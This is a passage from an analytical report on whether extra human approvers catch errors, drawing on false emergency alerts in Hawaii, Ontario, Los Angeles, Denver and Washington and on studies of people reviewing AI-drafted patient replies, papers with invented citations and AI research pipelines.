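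### Why incidents do not give a detection rate

Both Citibank cases became news because the approvals failed. A mistaken payment that an approver stops rarely becomes an incident, so a list of incidents leaves out the errors that approvers caught. FEMA's knowledge of mistaken alerts has the same gap.

Quartz reports ten "near misses" at Citigroup, cases in which the bank processed a wrong amount but could recover the money. We can't calculate the approvers' detection rate from this count alone, because they could have stopped 990 of 1,000 faulty payments (99 per cent) or ten of 20 (50 per cent).

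Hospital incident reports have the same problem, even when they record whether staff double-checked. Alsulami and colleagues describe a review of 195 medication errors that staff at a Glasgow children's hospital reported between 1994 and 1999. Of these, 130 occurred despite a double check, 58 without one, and the records were unclear for seven. Double checks seem at first to have made errors more likely.

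The answer depends on what share of doses nurses double-checked, which the reports do not show. With 130 errors among double-checked doses and 58 among the rest, the double-checked doses would have had a quarter of the error rate of the others if nurses double-checked 90 per cent of all doses. If nurses double-checked half, the double-checked doses would have had more than twice the error rate. The two rates would be equal if nurses double-checked about 69 per cent.

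Staff at the Glasgow pharmacy reported 18 dispensing errors in the 22 months before it introduced double checks and 21 in the 43 months afterwards, a fall from 9.8 to about 6 a year. This comparison is more informative than a count of errors that got past a check, but the numbers are so small that chance could explain the fall. Staff might also have become more or less willing to report mistakes when the policy changed.

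Many errors never enter an incident record. The Glasgow hospital had 195 reports over 65 months, or three a month. In Sydney, observers and a reviewer identified 3,098 errors in 5,140 doses. The hospitals differed, and the Sydney study counted many minor departures from procedure, but differences in care alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

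## Emergency alerts sent in error

Governments have published minute-by-minute accounts of some false public alerts. In the two best-documented cases, in Hawaii and Ontario, one employee could send the alert without anyone else's approval. In Los Angeles, staff reportedly had nothing on their screens to suggest a fault. None of the public accounts describes two approvers who read a contradictory alert and both missed the contradiction. The cases therefore help judge what a second approver could have seen, but not how often one would notice a contradiction.

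### Hawaii's missile alert

On the morning of 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent the whole state a false warning of an incoming missile. In *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, Wiley (2018) presented the FCC's preliminary findings to its commissioners.

The alert began with a drill. The night supervisor wanted to test the incoming day shift at the handover, when officers would find it hardest to respond properly. The day supervisor thought the drill was for the night officers, so was not in position to supervise it. At 8:05 a.m. the night supervisor phoned the day officers, pretending to be the military's Pacific Command, and played a recording.

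The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise". In between, it departed from the agency's drill script and used wording meant for a real missile alert, including the sentence "this is not a drill". Three officers heard it over a speakerphone. In a later written account, the officer at the alerting terminal reported hearing "this is not a drill" but not "exercise". At 8:07 this officer picked the live missile template from a menu and clicked "yes" to confirm.

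The other officers heard "exercise" and understood that no missile was coming. Each listener seems to have acted on one half of the contradiction, much as Otero and Kintsch's readers often remembered only one of two conflicting statements. Wiley does not mention anyone objecting that the recording contradicted itself. But a second approver who believed the word "exercise" could have stopped the alert without noticing the contradiction.

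If the sender had needed a colleague's consent, either of the other two officers would probably have refused. Neither had the chance, because the first sign in the room that a live alert had gone out came at 8:08, when the sender's phone sounded. Still, a colleague told "it's real, sign here" would have been under great pressure and primed to believe it, and might have agreed. Also, by the time the two officers described what they had understood, everyone knew the alert was false.

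The officer who sent the alert refused to speak to the FCC's investigators, who could not judge whether the written account was true. The officer may instead have known about the drill and chosen the live template by accident. A colleague would then have had to notice the wrong template, which was difficult because the software used one interface and one login for both live alerts and tests. The prompt read "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" in both cases and did not show the text again. Wiley added that stored templates made it easy to click through the steps without paying attention to the message.

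The FCC's investigators considered the most important weakness in the agency's procedures to be the lack of any safeguard against one person's mistake. Hawaii responded by requiring two credentialed officers to sign in and validate every alert and test. This rule would have allowed one of the doubting colleagues to block the false alert. But because it also covers tests, the officers will validate many harmless messages, and people tend to search less carefully when faults are rare. As Wiley describes it, the rule also does not require the second officer to reach a judgement before hearing the first officer's.

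The agency made other changes at the same time. Supervisors must now receive advance notice of drills, and the agency asked its software vendor to separate tests from live alerts more clearly. It also suspended missile drills during its own investigation. If false alerts became rarer afterwards, nobody could tell how much the two-officer rule had helped.

### Ontario's nuclear alert

On 12 January 2020, people across Ontario received an alert about a nonexistent incident at the Pickering nuclear power station. An Ontario government investigation found that a duty officer at the provincial emergency centre had sent the alert while practising.

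At each change of shift, a duty officer logged in to the live alerting system to check that it worked, logged out, and then sent a practice alert from a separate training system. That morning the officer logged in to the live system, believed they had switched to the training one, loaded a pre-scripted nuclear message and sent it at 7:23 a.m. The two systems used the same password and templates, and both could be open at once. They differed in font, background colour and the words "live" and "training". The live system also required the officer to enter their password again as a final confirmation step.

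The officer meant the message as practice but sent it on the live system, and nothing in the text revealed this contradiction. The templates carried no label such as "exercise", so an approver who read only the text would have seen a consistent nuclear alert. To object, the approver would have needed to know that the officer was practising or that nobody had reported an incident. Ontario now labels all its test messages, so if one enters the live system, its text will show that it is a test.

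The centre's written policy did not require a supervisor to review or approve an alert. In interviews, however, staff described a shared understanding that in a real emergency the Duty Operations Chief, a manager who might be on call elsewhere, approved alerts by phone, email or conversation. The software let one user write and send an alert without this approval, and it had no preview of the complete message.

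Writing the custom down would probably not have prevented the mistake. The officer thought the message was practice, and people do not ask a manager to approve practice. A rule that relies on the sender to request approval fails whenever the sender does not realise that the alert is real. If the live system had held the message until a second person approved it, the officer's belief would not have mattered, because the second person would have seen a nuclear alert awaiting approval and would surely have asked why.

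A two-person rule also requires two people on duty, but interviewees told the investigators that new duty officers regularly worked alone or with another new officer. Both officers on duty that morning had about six weeks' experience at the centre, and a flood emergency had cut their training short. The sender was working a seventh consecutive day and a third consecutive 12-hour shift. In the hospital trial of independent double checks, working in pairs did not measurably benefit less experienced nurses, so an agency should not count on two tired novices to perform like two experienced officers.

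The centre now requires two duty officers to conduct the shift-change test, and the live and training systems have different logins. The provincial ministry also said it would recommend to the council that oversees Canada's alerting system that two people verify every live alert.

The Hawaii alert was already well known when this happened. Trainees had raised it during the centre's course in November 2019, but interviewees said they received no specific instructions on how to prevent or handle a similar mistake. The investigators found no evidence that Ontario, the council or Pelmorex (which owns the alerting system) had changed anything because of Hawaii.

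### Delays in correcting false alerts

Hawaii took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones and broadcasters, and Ontario took 108. In both cases staff knew about the mistake within about two minutes, so they spent almost all of that time deciding what to do and doing it.

The times in Ontario's official account divide the delay into three stages.

| Stage | Time | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| False alert to a draft correction | 7:23–8:10 a.m. | 47 |
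| Draft to approval by the deputy solicitor general | 8:10–8:43 a.m. | 33 |
| Approval to the second alert | 8:43–9:11 a.m. | 28 |

In the first stage, the sender phoned an off-duty supervisor, who said to follow the cancellation procedure. The second duty officer phoned the on-call supervisor, who asked how the cancellation would be sent, but the officer did not know. The on-call supervisor told another supervisor, who told a third. Six supervisors eventually took part, three of them off duty. Most of the centre's supervisors had no access to the alerting system and no training on it.

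The centre's "End Alert" procedure explicitly covered alerts issued in error and required the duty officer to draft an ending message in the same format as the original. The duty officers instead spent the time seeking directions for this step. Nobody mentioned the procedure that morning or in later interviews.

Pelmorex advised against a second alert. Its staff told the centre that the first had expired, and later argued that another intrusive message would undermine public trust. From 8:08 to 8:35, two supervisors exchanged text messages about how to word a correction and whether it should interrupt phones and broadcasts as the first alert had. On a conference call at 8:15, the deputy solicitor general said that they and the ministry's communications staff would have to approve the wording.

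The wording was approved at 8:43, but at 8:48 the Solicitor General's office asked for a small change to make it clearer that nothing had happened at Pickering. At 8:50 a supervisor sent the centre the approved wording for immediate release. The deputy solicitor general then told another supervisor to include the change, and the supervisor replied that the wording had already gone to the centre. The deputy also asked why the alert had not been sent. It went out at 9:11.

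Involving more people also brought in more misleading information. A reactor at Pickering had briefly lost power to some equipment during planned maintenance that night, and for a while senior officials discussed this in emails as a possible cause of the alert. The sender could have ruled it out immediately, because they had not acted on any information about an incident.

Consultation explains only part of the 108 minutes. The centre also had no template for a correction, and its staff were answering a large number of calls. The clearest delay from approval was the 33 minutes between the draft and its acceptance, although the two supervisors were still debating how to send the message for much of that time.

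In Hawaii, by contrast, the only outside consultation in the timeline was quick. At 8:30, 23 minutes after the alert, the agency called FEMA to ask whether a correction qualified for a particular event code, and everyone on the call agreed within 45 seconds. The agency had cancelled the alert at 8:12, which stopped further transmission but did not remove the message from phones or tell anyone that they were safe. Staff phoned county agencies and broadcasters, posted on social media at 8:20, and met at 8:27 to discuss a second alert. After an official logged in, writing and sending the second alert took another 14 minutes. The agency had never planned for a false alert, and Wiley attributed the delay to that.

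Both governments responded by preparing for future corrections. Hawaii created a template, and Ontario adopted a procedure for sending an "end alert" message immediately. If officials approve the wording beforehand, they only have to check whether the danger is real before sending a correction. Hawaii's agency had confirmed with Pacific Command by 8:10 that there was no danger.

### Los Angeles

On 9 January 2025, while several wildfires were burning, Los Angeles County prepared a phone alert for the area threatened by the Kenneth Fire. At 3:56 p.m. the alert went to the entire county, which has nearly 10 million residents. Los Angeles County (2025) told a member of Congress that staff had targeted the message correctly. The county was not aware of any obvious anomaly on their screens while they wrote and sent the alert, and the fault became apparent only after the public received it.

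Genasys, which supplies the software, traced the problem to the second version of its user interface but could not reproduce it. If Genasys is right, an approver could have found that the text, the chosen zones and the location of the fire all agreed, because the mistargeting would have been hidden.

The county and its supplier both had an interest in showing that staff had used the software properly, and the letter describes only what the county knew at the time. It also does not give the number of people who approved the alert. In the chain it describes, commanders in the field decide on an evacuation, a county representative at the command post relays their request, and a unit in the emergency operations centre sends the message. None of these people can check the area that the software will use unless the software displays it.

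Genasys added a warning that users see when an alert is about to go to the whole county. Unlike Citibank's warning, it appears only when something is unusual. It will work only if the software can detect the wrong area before transmission. Nobody has reproduced the fault, so the county can't be sure that it arises early enough to trigger the warning.

Over the following days, some phones kept receiving alerts that were no longer active. The county was first told that mobile phone equipment had regained power and released stored messages. Each text may have been accurate when an official approved it but false by the time it arrived. Approvers cannot prevent this, but the county now puts the date and time in its templates so that people can recognise an old alert.

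#### Alerts that came late or not at all

Too much checking can also be dangerous because it delays alerts. California's state auditor examined the same fires and found that officials sent many evacuation alerts late. According to the Los Angeles Times' *More failures found in L.A.’s response to 2025 fires, per state auditors* (2026), the county fire department once took more than 40 minutes to confirm the location of a fire in Altadena. The evacuation order reached phones in that part of Altadena more than an hour after the department learned of a possible threat. In nine zones, the order arrived when the fire was within half a mile or already there.

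The 40 minutes were spent establishing the facts, not reading and approving a message, so they do not measure the delay caused by multiple approvals. Approvals would have added more time. All but one of the 19 people killed in the Eaton fire died in west Altadena, where the alerts were late.

One zone in the middle of Altadena never received an evacuation alert, even though the county had listed it as under an evacuation order. The county blamed a system issue. Nobody could have caught this by reading a draft alert, but someone could have caught it by comparing the list with the alerts already sent.

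CBS News' *California audit finds gaps in emergency alerts during Eaton and Palisades fires* reports that the auditor recommended a check of this kind, in which the state's emergency office would verify through a second source that local agencies had sent their alerts. A late check cannot recall a false alert, but it can prompt someone to send a missing one. It also relies on different information from what the approvers saw, as did the employee who found Citigroup's $81 trillion error.

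### Denver's three errors

Denver began requiring at least three approvals after three errors in 2026. In January, officials meant to tell people in a two-block area to shelter, but the alert went to the whole city. City officials blamed a software or configuration problem.

In April another alert, about a reported robbery, went to the whole city. CBS News' *Denver tornado alarms sounded by mistake when official "skipped" protocols, officials say* attributes it to an official's mistake, while Denver7 reports that the city suspected a configuration problem like the one in January. An approver might have caught an official choosing the wrong area, but a software fault could have been invisible to them, as the one in Los Angeles was.

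In the third error, a fire department employee turned on tornado sirens by hand after a caller reported an unconfirmed tornado. A tornado watch was in effect, meaning conditions could produce a tornado, but the National Weather Service had not issued a warning. The city's protocol required staff to verify such a report first, but the manual controls let the employee skip that step. One resident told CBS News that her family had stayed in the basement for nearly an hour.

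Under the new rules, the office of the public safety director must give one of the three approvals for a localised phone alert. The director of emergency management or a designee must directly authorise a city-wide alert. These rules should help when an official makes a poor decision or chooses the wrong area on a screen that the approvers can see.

Multiple approvals would do much less to prevent a repeat of the January fault. All three approvers would see a request for a two-block area, because nobody would intend to send a city-wide alert. The approvals could also delay urgent warnings. If each of the three took three minutes, one after another, people near an armed suspect would wait nine minutes longer for the warning.

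The city also switched to Reverse Emergency Notifications for most incidents. It says these can target an area more precisely than Wireless Emergency Alerts. More precise targeting could do more than extra approvals to prevent a local message from reaching the whole city. But Denver7 tells residents to sign up if they want these notifications, so people who have not may miss a warning that a wireless alert would have delivered.

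Denver uses a different kind of check for sirens, requiring staff to get confirmation from the National Weather Service before sounding them for bad weather. A second person in the fire department might have believed the same caller, but the weather service would have known that it had not issued a warning. The rule works only if staff cannot bypass it. The city had deliberately given the emergency office, the airport and a fire department team access to the sirens so that they could respond quickly. After the mistake, the emergency office said it was reviewing that policy.

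### Conflicting words in Michigan and Texas

In February 2026, Michigan State University's security centre sent students, parents and alumni a self-contradictory live text reading "DRILL, EMERGENCY, ACTIVE VIOLENCE INCIDENT". It sent the text during its monthly practice with the emergency notification form. FOX 47 News reports that a correction followed two minutes later.

The message makes sense if "drill" describes everything that follows. Someone who receives it without warning, days before the anniversary of a shooting that killed three students, can easily think "drill" is the word that doesn't belong. One student said he thought something might be wrong because it had happened before. An approver who knew about the exercise would probably have read the message as intended. To catch the mistake, that approver would also have needed to see that the message was about to go out live. The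 police chief did not say whether anyone had to approve it.

FOX 47's article contradicts itself, dating the shooting to 2021 in one sentence and to 2023 in another. A note at the end says that AI helped convert a journalist's broadcast report into the article and that the editorial team verifies all reporting. Any checking that took place missed the error, but the note does not specify who introduced the wrong year or how many editors read the text.

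In May 2026, Austin police sent two conflicting alerts, first an order to evacuate and later a notice ending an order to shelter, without consulting the city's emergency office or the regional body that manages the alerting system. KUT News does not report how many people in the department approved them. An earlier alert that month had told nearly 52,000 people in South Austin to shelter from a "dangerous violent person with warrants". It did not name the city or the neighbourhoods at risk, and some recipients thought it was fake.

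A few days later the police did consult the emergency office before sending a city-wide alert about a shooting spree. An official there thought this alert went better, and Martin Ritchey, the regional body's head of emergency communications, praised it for naming the areas to avoid. This one case does not show that consultation improved the alert, because the police had just received public criticism and might have written more carefully anyway. Ritchey warned that sending a message late, or not at all, "can be even worse than sending a bad message".

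### Washington's tsunami sirens

On 29 November 2026, sirens along the coast of Washington state told people to move to higher ground. A magnitude 7.4 earthquake had struck near Alaska's Aleutian Islands. The cause of the sirens was still unclear in early reports, including Sen's *Tsunami sirens accidentally activated along Washington state coastline, prompting evacuations*.

Washington's Emergency Management Division soon accepted responsibility. Its alert centre had received a tsunami warning for Alaska. *WA Emergency Management takes blame for false tsunami siren*, by Goldstein-Street, reports a spokesperson's statement that staff activated the sirens "before fully understanding the warning". The National Weather Service had never warned of a threat to Washington. The sirens therefore contradicted the warning that prompted them, and anyone who read which area it covered could have noticed.

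The tsunami centre's message may itself have been unclear. *The Night the Sirens Sent Us Up the Hill*, from a local newsletter by seagullsentinal, reports that the centre first put parts of Alaska under a warning and said it was still assessing the rest of the West Coast. The Washington Emergency Management Division's *United States Tsunami Alerting Assessment 2026 Executive Summary* (2026) had already listed the phrase "danger still being evaluated" as a high priority for clarification or removal. The division has not said that this phrase misled its staff, but two people who read the same ambiguous warning could both misread it.

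Washington also had plenty of time for a second reading. FOX 13 Seattle's *WA reviews tsunami siren procedures after false alarm from Alaska earthquake* cites state modelling in which waves from a much stronger Alaskan earthquake take 3.5 to 4 hours to reach the outer coast. A ten-minute second approval would have used about 5 per cent of that time. The division explained that it was "in our nature to act quickly" when communities might be in danger. In its statement, it promised a review but did not say who made the decision or whether anyone had to approve it.

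According to the newsletter, the first sirens sounded at about 7:25 p.m., and the state announced online at 8:03, about 38 minutes later, that there was no threat. Pacific County gave its explanation at 9:18. The county said it had no information to gather because there had never been a threat, but the people waiting on the hills needed to know there was no threat. A town council member heard reports of gridlock and minor collisions during the evacuation.

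Earlier false alarms on the same coast had different causes:

- In 2018, an official in Jefferson County tested a new phone app and set off the sirens in neighbouring Clallam County, as Insurance Journal (2018) reported. State officials blamed human error and a lack of restrictions in the app, according to The Daily Herald's *Human error blamed for false tsunami warning in Clallam Co*.
- In another year, a test button played a volcano warning over more than 50 sirens instead of chimes and a test announcement. Someone had programmed the button incorrectly, as Peninsula Daily News' *Warning siren ‘oops’ was a computer programming error* explains.

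A second approver might have questioned using an untried app, but would have had no reason to object to a routine test with a button labelled for tests.

### The lack of before-and-after evidence

Nobody appears to have published a trial of multi-person approval for public alerts, or a comparison of an agency's false alerts before and after it adopted such a rule. The official accounts explain why agencies introduced their two-officer and three-approval rules but do not measure their effects.

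An agency that only counted its false alerts would need a very long time to learn whether a second approver prevents them. Suppose it sends one false alert every five years and a second approver would stop half of them. The agency could expect two false alerts in the ten years before it added the second approver and one in the ten years after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It would learn much more by recording every draft that an approver rejected and why, or by occasionally planting a faulty draft in a closed test system.

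The table shows what the public accounts establish about each main case. "Not stated" means the accounts do not specify who had to approve the alert.

| Case | What conflicted | Who had to approve | Could an approver have seen it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii, 2018 | "Exercise" and "this is not a drill" in the drill recording | Nobody except the sender | Yes, by listening to the whole recording |
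| Ontario, 2020 | A practice message and the live system | Nobody under the written policy; a manager by custom | Yes, if they knew it was practice or that there was no incident |
| Los Angeles, 2025 | The chosen zones and the area that received the alert | Not stated | No, according to the county |
| Michigan State University, 2026 | A "drill" text and its live release | Not stated | Yes, if the screen showed that it was live |
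| Austin, 2026 | An order to evacuate and the end of an order to shelter | Nobody outside the police | Yes, with both alerts in view |
| Denver, January 2026 | A two-block target and a city-wide alert | Not stated | Probably not |
| Denver, April 2026 | A local incident and a city-wide alert | Not stated | Only if an official chose the wrong area |
| Denver sirens, 2026 | Tornado sirens and the absence of a tornado warning | Protocol required verification, which the employee skipped | Yes, by asking the National Weather Service |
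| Washington, 2026 | A warning for Alaska and sirens in Washington | Not stated | Yes, by reading which area the warning covered |

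## When the reviewed text was written by AI

People who approve AI-written text have let through many errors they could have found. In a simulation, physicians failed to correct about two-thirds of the AI-drafted replies that contained errors. Expert reviewers at computer science conferences passed hundreds of papers that cited nonexistent works. In a 2026 experiment, a research workflow with human approval points released far fewer flawed studies than an automated one, but the approvals explain only part of the difference.

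### What changes for the approver

A colleague who doesn't understand a subject often writes about it clumsily, which puts the reader on guard. A language model can write smoothly whether or not its statements are true, so the approver loses that warning. This is an argument rather than a measured effect on approvers, but related research supports it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an AI answer was accurate.

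Fluency can also hide a lack of relevant knowledge. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers built a tool that compares AI-drafted replies with real ones, and used it to evaluate six models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, said that AI "can sound like a doctor but not think like one". According to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026), the AI drafts often missed clinical context.

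AI drafts can also be long. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison of replies to 50 negative patient messages, in which the AI's replies were about three times as long as the clinicians'. Glenberg and colleagues found that readers miss more contradictions in longer texts, so approvers may miss more in a long draft. For phone alerts, the length limit removes most of this problem.

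Some AI errors don't look like human slips. A person copying a reference may get the year wrong or misspell a name, but a language model can invent the whole work, with a suitable title, believable authors and a link that opens a different, real paper. A reader who follows the link and sees a paper may stop checking. Other AI errors look ordinary, such as a misspelt medicine or out-of-date advice, so an approver's experience with colleagues' mistakes is still useful.

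AI text also gives the approver more to check than a template does, because any sentence could be wrong, not just the filled-in blanks. Mitchell and colleagues add that long AI outputs often have no single correct answer to compare them with. This is less of a problem for an approver who is looking only for contradictions.

### Physicians reviewing AI drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians correct errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area took part. Each reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and could edit a reply before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors.

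Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft misspelt a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and on average they missed two-thirds of the four faulty drafts. Only one corrected all four. Only five noticed the problem in the reply about the child, even though the signs were in the message the draft was answering. That error resembles an alert that contradicts its source, but recognising it also takes medical knowledge.

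Between 35 and 45 per cent of the physicians sent each faulty draft without edits. At least 65 per cent missed each error, so at least 20 per cent must have edited the draft and left the error in place. An approver's edit is therefore weak evidence that the approver checked the message's facts.

In a survey afterwards, 90 per cent of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75 per cent called them safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the drafts without errors may have made the physicians less alert, as in earlier research on automation bias. They didn't vary the number of drafts with errors to test this explanation.

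Because the errors were planted, the miss rate in everyday work could be higher or lower. All the physicians reviewed AI drafts, so the simulation can't show whether they would have missed the same errors in a colleague's draft.

Clinicians who use such tools at work often ignore the drafts. Hu and colleagues reviewed live trials in which clinicians used 12 per cent of 21,323 drafts in one health system and an average of 20 per cent in another. In a third trial, clinicians sent only 2.6 per cent of drafts with little or no editing. This is far below the 35 to 45 per cent in the simulation, partly because clinicians at work could choose which drafts to use. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* similarly found that clinicians in live trials adopted few drafts and almost always had to edit them.

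Clinicians' low use of AI drafts suggests that giving people an easy way to discard a draft reduces their exposure to its errors. An alerting officer can likewise go back to a tested template instead of repairing an AI draft. But low use doesn't show that clinicians catch the errors in the drafts they do send. They may reject one draft because of its tone or because it doesn't answer the question, and still miss a wrong fact in the next.

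Each physician in the simulation worked alone. If a second physician also missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and the two missed them independently, 44 per cent would get past both. With high dependence between the two, 56 per cent would. Even three independent reviewers would let through 30 per cent, so adding people would not make up for such a high individual miss rate.

In some of the studies reviewed by Hu and colleagues, several clinicians rated AI replies for qualities such as accuracy and empathy. They weren't deciding whether to release a message, so their ratings don't show how often a second approver would catch an error that the first had missed. In one of these studies, oncologists' replies became more consistent with one another when they started from AI drafts. This suggests that two approvers' checks may not be fully independent, because both may accept the same draft's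 account of the situation, including its mistakes.

### Invented references that passed peer review

At academic conferences, several people review the same paper. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, looked for references to nonexistent works in all 17,842 papers from three language-technology conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. The papers contained more than 740,000 references, too many to check by hand.

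Their software extracted the references and selected those that mentioned the conferences or arXiv, a large archive of research papers. It then compared each title with several databases and flagged the reference if no known title was at least 90 per cent similar. This left 4,104 suspicious references in 2,950 papers.

Sakai and colleagues then checked the flagged papers by hand, stopping at the first invented reference they found in each. They counted a reference as invented only if they found no matching work, or if the closest match differed in at least two important details, such as the title and the authors. They confirmed invented references in 295 papers, about a tenth of those flagged. The rest were mostly false alarms, often because the software had misread a reference.

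The true number is probably higher, because the software never examined many references and those checking by hand gave authors the benefit of the doubt. The count of affected papers rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025, or from 0.28 to 2.59 per cent of all papers. The same method produced both figures, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the rise.

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) reports that GPTZero, a company that makes software to detect AI-written text, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The software flagged references that it could not find on the web or in academic databases, and the company's experts then checked each flag to rule out real works that were hard to find. They identified 100 probably fabricated references in 53 papers. Each of these papers had passed review by three to five people.

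| | Sakai and colleagues | GPTZero, as described by Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Conferences | ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024 and 2025 | NeurIPS, 2025 |
| Papers scanned | 17,842 | 4,841 |
| Papers with invented references | 295 (1.7%) | 53 (1.1%) |
| Who confirmed them | The researchers | The company's own experts |

Other methods can give much higher figures. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted by NeurIPS and a computer security conference in 2025 contained at least two probable inventions. The audits therefore show that the problem exists and is growing, but not exactly how common it is.

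#### Why the reviewers missed them

Ansari sorted the 100 NeurIPS references by their most obvious fault. Sixty-six were entirely made up, and 27 mixed real and false details. Four gave a real link or identifier that belonged to another work. Ansari argues that these faults got past reviewers because each reference combined several kinds of deception, such as a false title that suited the subject and a link that worked.

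That explanation is untested, since Ansari classified only the references and did not observe any reviewers. A simpler and likely explanation for some of the references is that nobody read them closely. One listed its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others", and another named John Smith and Jane Doe. An expert who had read these entries would probably have questioned them.

Conferences don't usually ask reviewers to verify every reference. Ansari concludes that peer review currently has no effective check on citations. In the papers that Sakai and colleagues audited, the median reference list had 39 entries. At one minute each, checking them would take a reviewer about 40 minutes, and five reviewers would spend more than three hours repeating the same work. Sakai and colleagues add that reviewers are likely to notice an invented work only in a field they know very well, and that many now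 review unfamiliar topics under time pressure.

The audits therefore give some evidence of what happens when nobody has the task of looking for a fault, but they are poor evidence of how often several people miss one they are looking for. When nobody has that task, five approvals provide no more protection than one, as when nurses double-checked almost every step except the dose calculation. An agency that wants approvers to compare an alert's text with its settings has to give someone that job.

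The audits, like the bank and hospital incidents, can't provide a detection rate, because they leave out inventions that reviewers caught before publication. But reviewers do miss some. Ansari cites a check of papers under review for another AI conference, ICLR 2026, which found more than 50 inventions, including some in papers that reviewers had rated 8 out of 10.

Sakai and colleagues point out that authors may copy an invented reference from a search engine or reference manager that already contains the error, rather than get it directly from a language model. Ansari traced one of the invented NeurIPS references to an early version of another paper, whose authors had later corrected it. A reviewer who searched for that reference might have found it in the other paper's list and wrongly taken this as confirmation.

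Ansari cites a similar case in consulting, in which Deloitte refunded 98,000 Australian dollars because a report contained invented references. The errors therefore reached the client, but the refund doesn't show how many people at Deloitte had approved the report or whether any of them had checked its references.

### Approval points in AI-assisted social science

Zhu, Wang and Zhang's *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) provides some of the best evidence for human approval. They built two versions of an AI system that conducts a study, from choosing a question to drafting a paper. Both versions used the same language model and the same instructions for the tasks they shared.

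In the automated version, the model also wrote the code that prepared and analysed the data, and the system moved between stages without approval. The other version used fixed, repeatable code for the data and statistics, and a researcher had to approve the question, then the method, and finally publication. The researcher made the first two decisions before seeing the final results, so attractive results could not influence them.

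Zhu and colleagues ran each version 100 times, using four datasets. Three experts judged every run without being told which version had produced the study. They assessed whether the data could answer the question, whether the method could support a claim about cause and effect, and whether the text matched the results. The majority decided each point.

| Share of runs | Automated | With approvals and fixed code |
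|---|---|---|
| Data could answer the question | 37% | 83% |
| Method could support a causal claim | 31% | 65% |
| Text matched the results | 29% | 78% |
| Counted as a failure | 72% | 16% |

The third row is closest to what an approver does when looking for contradictions. It covers reported numbers that do not match the underlying analysis, conclusions that the results do not support, and invented references. Inventions were the main fault in 21 of the automated runs and three of the others. The improvement was largest for a little-known dataset of population registers from China's Qing dynasty, where failures fell from 88 to 16 per cent.

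#### How much the approvals contributed

The two versions differed in both their approvals and their code, so Zhu and colleagues ran another 80 studies to separate the effects. With fixed code, 35 per cent of runs failed without approvals and 20 per cent failed with them. When the model wrote its own code, the failure rates were 70 per cent without approvals and 45 per cent with them.

Failures were less common with approvals in both comparisons, but each rate comes from only 20 runs. The fall from 35 to 20 per cent is seven failures against four, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large almost half the time. Combined, the comparisons give 21 failures in 40 runs without approvals and 13 in 40 with them, a difference chance could still explain. The approvals probably helped, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

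#### When a refusal counts as a success

Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a failure only if the system put forward a study with a critical defect, so a run counted as a success if the researcher found a serious flaw and refused to publish. In one such run, the system tried to measure the effect of a rural health insurance scheme by comparing rural and urban residents. A statistical test showed that the two groups were already diverging before the scheme began. The AI reviewers at first played this down, but the researcher later refused to approve the study.

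This way of counting suits the purpose of an approval, which is to stop faulty output. It also explains why only 16 per cent of the runs with approvals counted as failures, even though 35 per cent had a method that could not support a causal claim. At least 19 of the 100 runs therefore had this flaw without counting as failures. In some, the researcher presumably refused publication. In others, the system may have withdrawn the causal claim, as it did in a study of health insurance for older people.

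The 16 per cent figure therefore does not mean that the other 84 per cent of runs produced good studies. The measure does not penalise refusing a sound study, so a researcher who refused everything would have had no failures. For an emergency agency, a refused alert is a success only if someone sends a correct one in time.

Counting refusals may also have weakened the blinding. Only the version with approvals could end in a refusal, so an assessor who saw one could tell which version produced it.

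The experiment also differs from layered sign-off because the approvals came at different stages and concerned different decisions, rather than one finished text. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how long the researchers spent on each decision or whether different researchers would have disagreed. Their results support placing a person with a specific question at an important stage, but they don't show what a second person adds by reading the same draft.

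### More drafts than approvers can read

AI can produce drafts faster than people can check them. Naito expresses the limit as:

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

When total reviewing time is fixed, adding drafts or approvers leaves less time for each review. Suppose an office receives 100 drafts a day and has 600 minutes to review them. It can spend six minutes on each draft, or three minutes per approver if two people must read every draft. If the number of drafts triples, each approver has only one minute per draft.

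The office may not notice the harm. Suppose 2 per cent of its drafts are faulty, and its approvers catch 60 per cent of the faulty ones when they review 100 drafts a day but only 40 per cent when they review 300. The number they catch doubles from 1.2 to 2.4 a day, which looks like an improvement, but the number they miss rises from 0.8 to 3.6, and the office may never discover those.

Naito's main argument is that extra staff only postpone the problem if the workload keeps growing by a steady percentage. If an office begins with *s* times the reviewing time it needs, and the workload grows at a yearly rate *g*, it will run out after:

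*t* = ln(*s*) / ln(1 + *g*) years

With twice the time it needs now and a workload growing 30 per cent a year, the office would run out of spare time in about 2.6 years. At 15 per cent, it would take about five years. Requiring a second full reading of every draft would use up the spare time immediately.

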